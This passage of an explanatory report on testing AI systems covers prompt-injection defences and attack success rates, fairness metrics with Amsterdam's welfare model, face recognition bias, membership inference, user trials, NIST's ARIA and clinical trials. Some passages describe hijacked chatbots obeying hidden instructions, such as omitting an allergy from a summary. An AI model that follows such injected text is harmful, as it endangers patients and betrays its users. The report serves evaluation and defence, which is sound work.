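On these figures, CausalArmor stops most attacks with little loss of usefulness, while PiGuard gives similar protection but reduces usefulness by a quarter. Repeat Prompt reduces usefulness more than CausalArmor does and stops few attacks. However, a leaderboard is weak evidence for choosing a product, and an attacker who adapted to CausalArmor might well succeed more than 3.7% of the time.

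Developers' own tests also show large reductions. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined many techniques known to work, making roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per condition. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, safeguards reduced the rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

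Safeguards against misuse by users have a similar drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity filters block some harmless requests. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but refused more legitimate ones too.

Even a low rate of false alarms can matter, because attacks are usually much rarer than ordinary use. Suppose the hospital receives 20,000 letters a month and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them. Staff would then deal with 200 wrongly blocked letters every month, perhaps to stop a single attack in a year. That might be worth it if the attack could expose every patient's record, but to decide, the hospital needs to know both how many letters the filter wrongly blocks and how many attacks it stops.

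### Shared tools and ordinary security checks

In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, a free, open-source program that helps developers and users measure how much certain types of attack reduce an AI system's performance. If a weed detector finds 80 of 100 weeds in normal photographs but only 50 in photographs that a tester has deliberately altered, the attack has reduced its recall by 30 percentage points. Testers need both figures, because a poor detector might find only 50 weeds without any attack.

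MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, follows the same principle in its jailbreak benchmark, which compares a chatbot's safety under normal conditions with its safety when prompts try to defeat its safeguards. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, which corrects faulty scenarios and adds tasks involving data theft and phishing. Such shared software saves each laboratory from building its own, but any fixed attacks it includes will become outdated.

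None of these tools replaces an ordinary security check of the surrounding system, because an attacker who can guess an administrator's password doesn't need to deceive the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional cybersecurity, where testers scan software for known flaws, attempt break-ins and check who can read which data.

These checks can also limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions two established principles that organisations have begun to apply to AI agents. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs, and zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the system's own network.

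A tester can check permissions without involving the model, by logging in with the chatbot's account and trying each forbidden action. If the account can't send email outside the hospital, a hijacked chatbot can't use it to do so, no matter how the hidden instruction is worded. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on whether the red team thought of the right wording. But permissions can't prevent misuse of actions the chatbot needs for its job. For example, a chatbot that writes summaries could still follow a hidden instruction to leave out an allergy.

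## Tests of fairness, privacy and other ethical requirements

A hospital's chatbot can be accurate on average and hard to attack, but still serve elderly patients worse than young ones or reveal whose records its developer used for training. Testers can measure both faults, but other ethical requirements have no error rate to measure. Testers have to read documents and interview people to find out whether the hospital has a legitimate purpose for the chatbot, whether a doctor can overrule it and whether a patient can appeal against its advice.

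### Technical tests and process checks

AI Verify, a voluntary framework from Singapore, uses both methods. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out outcomes, processes and evidence for its 11 principles. To check human oversight, a tester might ask for the written procedure for overruling the system and records of when staff used it. An organisation can do these process checks itself or bring in an independent assessor.

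AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists technical tests for the principles of fairness, robustness and explainability, meaning how well people can see which inputs led to a result. The tester loads the model and a test dataset into a software toolkit, which compares the model's outputs without examining its internal workings. The other eight principles, including human oversight, are assessed only through process checks.

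A document can show that an organisation has a procedure, but not that anybody follows it. Testers can sometimes check this with a measurement. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a doctor to review every AI-generated summary, and an expert panel finds errors in 2% of a random sample. If the doctors approved the last 2,000 summaries without changing any, they probably missed about 40 faulty ones, so the review isn't working.

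### Definitions of fairness

To test fairness, testers compare a system's results for different groups, but the verdict depends on which results they compare. For a model that flags welfare applications for investigation, common definitions include:

- Equal selection rates: the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the model wrongly flags the same share of the people in each group who don't need investigating (the false positive rate), and misses the same share of those who do.
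- Equal predictive value: the same share of the model's flags is correct in each group. This is precision, calculated group by group.

These definitions can conflict. For example, a model might check two groups of 1,000 applications, where 50% of group A and 20% of group B need investigating. In both groups, the model finds 80% of these cases, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
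|---|---|---|
| Applications that need investigating | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Applications that don't need investigating | 500 | 800 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The model has equal predictive value and misses the same share of cases in each group. But an applicant in group A whose application is in order is four times as likely to face an investigation as a similar applicant in group B. The developer can't remove this difference while keeping the 80% figures, because they determine the false positive rate:

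false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

Here b is the base rate, the share of the group that needs investigating. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. In general, if two groups have different base rates and the model correctly flags some cases and wrongly flags others, then precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups.

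This impossibility result rules out exact equality, but the gaps can still be small. If the model found 95% of the cases in each group and 95% of its flags were correct, the two groups' false positive rates would be 5% and about 1.3%. The gap would fall from 15 percentage points to less than four, with predictive value still equal. More informative data may therefore improve fairness more than adjusting a weak model would.

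When the developer can't improve the model, the organisation can choose the measure that matches the worst harm. In triage, that is probably the share of emergencies the system misses in each group. In welfare investigations, it may be the share of people investigated without cause. The organisation could also equalise false positive rates by setting a different cut-off score for each group, but it would then treat applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which may be unlawful.

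The base rates may also be wrong. If investigators have checked group A more closely for years, their records will show more faulty applications there even if both groups make mistakes equally often. A test that treats those records as ground truth will reproduce this imbalance. The organisation would have to investigate a random sample from each group to check the rates.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

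Amsterdam ran into most of these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists code, documents and results, which they analysed in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

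The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that largely adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, but the designers knew that other inputs could be correlated with these. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas city staff flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

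Before using the model on real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. As its measure of fairness, the city chose the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several other measures for the original model:

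| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. Judging by the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating, so the measures were bound to conflict to some extent. The gap was wider when nationality was grouped by region. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

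The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that needed investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a need for investigation. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. The city reported in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

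Other gaps grew. The share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate differed more between full-time parents and other applicants. Such a trade-off was likely because reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants. But a more accurate model can narrow one gap without widening the others, as in the 95% example, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

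From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model mostly led to more investigations, not fewer, and an investigation was hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

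Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low, which is plausible because far more of the cases in the training data needed investigating than in real life. A higher cut-off would have reduced wrong flags, but it might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained. The pilot was harder to interpret because the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city had no current human decisions to compare with the model's. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers for comparison.

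A weakness of the analysis is its reliance on the city, which ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals because privacy law prevented it from releasing individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

### Face recognition

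In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 vendors to compare their error rates between demographic groups. According to ID Tech, a trade news site, some of the algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

Error rates in facial recognition still differ widely between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a software vendor, reports that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how common the errors are, so buyers also need the rates themselves. If the rate for the men were one in a million, for example, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable for unlocking a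 phone but not for searching a database of millions.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published such rates for software that police forces use. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police can set a threshold, a similarity score below which the software returns nothing.

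For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for the faces of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. But if the person isn't in the database, every face the software returns is wrong, so the threshold matters a great deal.

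| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was five times as high, but the difference had grown from 10 to 57 percentage points. A tester who reported only the ratio would conclude that lowering the threshold made the software fairer. Broad categories can also mislead. At 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for all Black volunteers but 0.4% for Black men.

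A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives but not all the differences between racial groups. At that threshold, the software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

The person in the database who is falsely matched is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the picture. NPL therefore also estimated what would happen if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of the false top matches fell from 37% to 9%. NPL concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. Even so, 9% is far out of proportion to Black women's share of the arrests in NPL's data, which was about 1%.

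The test was easier for the software than police work is. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and high-resolution, unlike many pictures from doorbell cameras. NPL also accepts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes it easier for a system to pass a small test. At 0.85, for example, NPL judged the differences not significant, but the test included only 60 Black women and 82 white women.

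The same problem affects the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which evaluates a system that compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist. NPL judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. However, only three volunteers caused false alerts at 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, and three people are too few to reveal much about differences between groups.

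### What the police did with the results

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in the database software in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

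The police did not necessarily lose three-quarters of their correct matches. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Many of the leads the police lost may have been false, or real police pictures may be so poor that correct matches also get low scores. To find out which explanation is right, the police would have to record which leads turned out to be correct at each threshold.

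The authorities refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a rate of correct matches of over 99% at the operational setting. In NPL's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. It had bought a new algorithm that, it said, could run without significant differences between groups. It also reissued training and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

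In the meantime the Home Office relied on the requirement that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that this safeguard did not always work. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. A tester who read only the training manual would have missed this failure, because the manual includes the safeguard.

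### A test for leaks of training data

Membership inference is a privacy test in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The answer alone can harm that person. For example, if a developer trained a model only on records of HIV patients, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour has HIV.

The attack works because models tend to fit their training data more closely than new data. A tester takes, say, 1,000 records from the training data (members) and 1,000 similar records from outside it (non-members). The tester runs the model on each record and notes the probability it assigns to the correct answer or, for an LLM, to the text of the record. The attack labels every record whose probability is above a chosen cut-off as a member.

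Suppose a membership inference attack is tested on 1,000 patient records from a model's training data (members) and 1,000 other records (non-members). It labels 60 of the members and 10 of the non-members as members. Its overall accuracy is (60 + 990) ÷ 2,000 = 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But 60 of the 70 records it picked out were members, so a few patients are quite exposed. The share of members found at a low false positive rate, here 6% at a rate of 1%, is therefore more informative than average accuracy.

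The score doesn't directly measure the risk to a patient, because half of the records in the test belonged to members. If the attacker used the method on a town where one resident in 100 was in the training data, only about 6% of the people it picked out would be members. The score can also be too high if the two sets of records differ in other ways. If the non-members' records are newer, for example, the attack may succeed by detecting mentions of newer drugs, even if the model memorised none of the records.

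A low score shows only that this attack failed, whereas differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, and a parameter, ε, sets the limit. Apart from a small technical allowance, no attack can correctly identify members at more than e^ε times the rate at which it wrongly picks non-members. With ε = 1, the maximum is about 2.7 times. The attack above reached six times, so if the developer had claimed ε = 1, the tester should suspect a mistake in the software. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, often most of all for small groups, so improving privacy can make the model less fair.

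Membership inference covers only training data. The hospital's chatbot could also reveal a record it retrieved from the hospital's database, so the tester should log in as one doctor and ask for the records of another doctor's patients.

### Political choices in technical form

Critics argue that fairness metrics turn a political choice into a technical one. When Amsterdam chose its metric, it decided which harm to spread evenly and among which groups, and its correction addressed only nationality. Residents might reasonably have chosen differently. Using these metrics also assumes that the city should score welfare applicants at all. A model that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would pass a test of equal treatment, even though few people would want their city to use it.

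A fairness score is still worth having, though these are good reasons not to treat it as an ethical verdict. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Officials there had no figures that could have given them a reason to stop. Amsterdam's measurements also revealed biases among its caseworkers, which would have continued unnoticed if the city had rejected the idea of a model outright.

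Measurement can also clarify the political choice. The police documents show what forces lost by raising the threshold and regained by lowering it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that this raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. Elected representatives could answer that question, which laboratory tests can't settle, if they saw the error rates at each threshold before the police chose one.

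## Trials with users before wide release

The National Physical Laboratory tested the police's face-matching software without investigators, so it could not discover that some investigators would misunderstand the matches. Testers can look for such problems before release by including users in the test.

### How users change the result

Users decide what to tell a system and what to do with its answer. Someone who asks a medical chatbot about a headache may not mention a fall two days earlier, because they don't see the connection. They may then take the advice "see a doctor if it gets worse" as reassurance. Doctors who use a chatbot will accept its mistakes if they trust it too much and ignore its correct warnings if they trust it too little.

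Suppose a doctor working alone recognises 80% of emergencies, a chatbot recognises 90%, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor treats a case as urgent whenever either of them identifies it as an emergency, together they catch 98% of emergencies (1 − 0.2 × 0.1), but with more false alarms. If the doctor acts only when both do, they catch 72% (0.8 × 0.9), which is worse than the doctor alone. A test of the chatbot alone would give 90% in both cases.

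### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

An Oxford-led randomised trial with about 1,300 people, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), compared how well LLMs assessed medical problems alone with how well people did when they used the same LLMs. The models did well alone, but according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, the collaboration failed when people asked them for advice.

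The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the LLM incomplete or incorrect information, and it sometimes responded with misleading or incorrect information.

Modest losses at each step add up. Suppose a chatbot identifies an illness correctly 95% of the time when it has all the facts and 40% of the time when an important one is missing. If half of its users leave that fact out, the chatbot will be correct about 68% of the time. If a quarter of the users who get the correct answer then misunderstand or disregard it, only about 51% of all users will come away with the right idea of what illness they have.

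EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly real people would do. A second LLM can play thousands of patients overnight, but the simulated tests were probably poor predictors because an LLM that has read a case description tends to state the relevant facts clearly, which a worried person may not do.

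According to the trial's paper, current LLMs are not ready for direct patient care. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing facts than GPT-4o, which is heise online's example of a model with near-perfect exam results. A developer who believes its own chatbot is better at this can repeat the comparison. The result also applies less directly to the hospital's chatbot, because its users are doctors and know which symptoms matter.

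### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to make testing with users part of a standard procedure, in a programme named Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks:

- TV Spoilers: the application discusses a television series without revealing what happens after a certain episode.
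- Meal Planner: it suggests meals that suit the user's diet, allergies and preferences.
- Pathfinder: it gives factual travel advice.

These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that an application that gives away an ending stands for one that gives away dangerous information, for example about biological materials. Meal Planner stands for worse service to some groups of people, and Pathfinder for confident false statements. The stand-ins let NIST use ordinary volunteers and repeat the tests for years. However, developers put far more effort into stopping their models from discussing biological weapons than into stopping them from revealing the plot of *Friends*, so failure on a stand-in task may be a poor predictor of failure on the serious risk.

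Every application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST used scripted prompts. The eight for Meal Planner all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, a vegetarian guest or a $50 budget. In red teaming, an attack succeeded if the application revealed something forbidden or withheld something permitted. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal to suit their own diet, and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues from the pilot.

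Some LLM answers can be checked against ground truth, such as whether a recipe contains nuts, so Schwartz and colleagues go too far when they argue that LLMs have so many uses that this comparison is irrelevant. But the comparison doesn't show whether the user would notice the nuts, or cook the meal anyway. Testers therefore report in the field questionnaire how likely they are to prepare the recommended meal. This measures an intention, which is easier to collect than behaviour but less reliable.

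### The scoring tree

NIST combines these judgements in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. The tree starts with single answers, such as one annotator's verdict on one dialogue, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. NIST combines the answers to each question into a question score, then combines the question scores into one score from the annotators and one from the testers. The average of these two is the score for that level of testing. Model testing has only an annotators' score, because a script can't fill in a questionnaire. The application's risk score is the highest of the three level scores.

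NIST (2025) gives the results for three of the applications:

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** (annotators only) | **0.72** | **2.29** | **6.30** |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** (average) | **2.88** | **3.55** | **3.39** |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
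| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing** (average) | **2.36** | **4.29** | **2.80** |
| **Risk score** (highest level) | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

Meal Planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The model-testing score is the average of the annotators' five question scores (9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95). The red-teaming score is the average of 3.74 and 3.05, and the field-testing score is the average of 3.56 and 2.03.

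Each level gave the worst score for one of the applications, so none could have replaced the other two. A developer who ran only the preset prompts would have rated TV Spoilers at 2.29 and missed field testers' complaints that it was unhelpful and incomplete, and one who ran only the field test would have rated Meal Planner at 2.80. Using the highest of the three scores keeps such problems visible, whereas averaging them would have reduced Meal Planner's score to 4.16.

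The disadvantage is that one unreliable level can decide the whole score. Greenberg and colleagues point out that Meal Planner's high scores in model testing come from small samples. They suggest that the levels may differ because users missed faults that the annotators spotted, because the model performs badly on single automated prompts, or because the prompts don't resemble real use. The prompts give some support to the last two explanations, since several begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which would be confusing if the script sent them without the rest of a conversation.

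The risk score also depends on how the tree combines scores. For TV Spoilers, the field testers' five question scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, and the tree uses their median, 5.00. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score, and the application's risk score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55.

The zero in that list is the score for whether the application revealed spoilers. Field testers apparently saw none, but annotators scored the same level of testing at 3.26 for broken rules. People who haven't watched a series can't always recognise a spoiler, and they are even less likely to notice when the application withholds something it should have told them. A trial therefore needs judgements from both field testers and annotators.

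NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each application did a different task. The scores also have no measure of uncertainty. In field testing, the annotators' score for superfluous information was 7.41 for Pathfinder and 7.42 for the other two applications. Three different applications are unlikely to produce such similar amounts of superfluous information, so this score probably reflects how the annotators worked or how NIST processed their answers.

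The annotators were often unsure. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and 111 times they could not tell. They skipped the question in another 223 judgements because of their answer to an earlier one. The share of violations could be from 25% to 40%, depending on how many of the 111 unclear cases were violations. A smaller set of judgements that NIST labels "calibrated" has 49 violations among 267 verdicts, or 18%. The two sets may cover different dialogues, but a range this wide would matter to anyone who had set a pass mark.

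NIST also chose which questions would count towards the risk score only after the tests. It plans to choose them at the design stage in future. In September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style test for organisations that want to run one.

ARIA is not a certification programme, and Schwartz and colleagues' rules forbid participants from advertising their involvement. Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). The lower branches of the tree are more useful to a developer than the score at the top because they distinguish a fault in the rules from other problems, such as out-of-date information.

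### Silent trials in hospitals

A hospital can't let an untested system influence the care of real patients, but volunteers with invented problems are a poor substitute for them. A silent trial is a compromise in which the system runs on cases as they arrive, but the staff who make the decisions don't see its output. Afterwards the testers compare the output with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to an obstruction. The model's accuracy is reported as an AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction a higher score than a randomly chosen infant without one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial, so it did no better than chance on live cases.

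The researchers looked for the cause and found several kinds of distribution shift. The infants' ages were different, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in a new format. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial cases. No infant's treatment had depended on the faulty version.

Silent trials can give misleading results when doctors' actions change the outcome. Suppose a model silently warns that 50 patients will deteriorate, and 30 do. Its precision appears to be 60%. But if ten of the others stayed well only because doctors noticed the danger themselves and treated them in time, the model was right about 40 patients, and its precision was 80%. Reading the patients' notes can correct some of this error.

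A silent trial also can't show whether the staff would have understood the warnings, believed them or had time to act on them. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a medical AI system as they would a treatment, by whether patients do better with it. That requires comparing patients whose care the system influences with patients whose care it doesn't.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

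The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this on a large scale. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries are struggling to maintain this because experienced breast radiologists are scarce. MASAI tested whether AI could save radiologists time without missing more cancers.

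Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in a mammography trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers. Random assignment should have made the groups alike in age, risk and everything else that affects cancer, apart from small random differences.

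*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The radiologists missed some of these cancers. The figures below come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) and a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

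| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to establish that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin set in advance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Even the upper end was within the margin, so AI-supported reading passed. But the confidence interval ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

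The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here treats interval cancers as the missed ones, so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. A screening method can raise this figure by finding more cancers that would never have caused harm. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared as interval cancers. Doctors might have found them at the next screening, when they would have been larger, or some might never have caused harm. The position paper favours the first, more optimistic explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Longer follow-up would help settle this.

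The trial tested a combination of software, radiologists and a rule for dividing the work between them. A clinic can't rely on the result if it lets the same software replace a radiologist completely. A country where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram can't rely on it either, because the comparison there would be with a single reader.

### The cost of finding out

The size of a trial depends on how rare the outcome is and how small a difference the testers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

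n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a chatbot alone gives the right advice in 90% of cases, but its users reach the right conclusion in only 70%. The formula gives about 60 cases per group, so a small company could discover the problem in a week. If AI support really reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, detecting the reduction would take almost 600,000 women per group, about eleven times as many as in MASAI. Even the difference in cancers found at screening took time to establish. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports that it was not quite statistically significant in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

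Silent trials fall between these extremes. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at groups that introduced models to predict when adult hospital patients would deteriorate. Of these groups, 71% reported a silent or similar evaluation, which lasted 4.4 months on average, and half reported a small clinical trial, which lasted 10.1 months on average. All the groups that reported lower hospital mortality had run such a trial. This doesn't prove that the trials helped, because a well-organised hospital is more likely both to run a trial and to improve its care, and a hospital that doesn't run one may never detect an improvement.

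Most developers should probably start with the inexpensive tests. An experiment with a few dozen users can reveal a confusing screen, and a silent trial can reveal a changed image format, before anyone spends years on a randomised trial of a faulty product. A randomised trial is worth the expense when the benefit is uncertain, the possible harm is serious and the system will affect a large number of people, as in national breast screening.

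### When a new version arrives first

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a commercial model, Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, over a year before the final results came out. A clinic that wanted to follow the evidence exactly would have had to buy or keep version 1.7.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, measured the effect of the update by running versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. They compared how often each version gave the highest risk score, 10. Version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. It also gave that score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, up from 25.2%.

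The old version gave a score of 10 to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, and the new version gave it to 89. But the new version raised 23 of the cancers to a 10 and lowered 24 others from a 10, so nearly a quarter of the 200 gained or lost that score. If a clinic sends only the highest scores to a second radiologist, the update would change which women get a second reading, even though the overall rate stayed almost the same.

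Rerunning stored examinations like this is quick and cheap, and it can show that a new version is no worse at scoring old images, but not how radiologists will respond to the new scores. For example, if they learned to dismiss a certain kind of false alarm from version 1.7, they might now dismiss a real cancer that looks similar. A clinic could reduce the risk by running the new version silently beside the old one for a few months and asking radiologists to read a sample of the cases where the two disagree.

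The problem is worse with chatbots, because their developers often replace the underlying model within months. A hospital can ask the supplier to keep the tested version available, but old versions keep their security faults. If the supplier won't keep it, the hospital needs a user test short enough to repeat with every update, though such a test will detect only fairly large changes.

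## Case reports from programmes that test applications

Companies seldom publish accounts of testing ordinary chatbots, so outsiders rarely learn how much work a test takes. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is a partial exception. Between February and May 2025, it paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, then published a report and case studies.

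Nine of the applications were already in full use when they were tested, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and only one was still at the testing stage. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to test an application than about which problems testing before release prevents.

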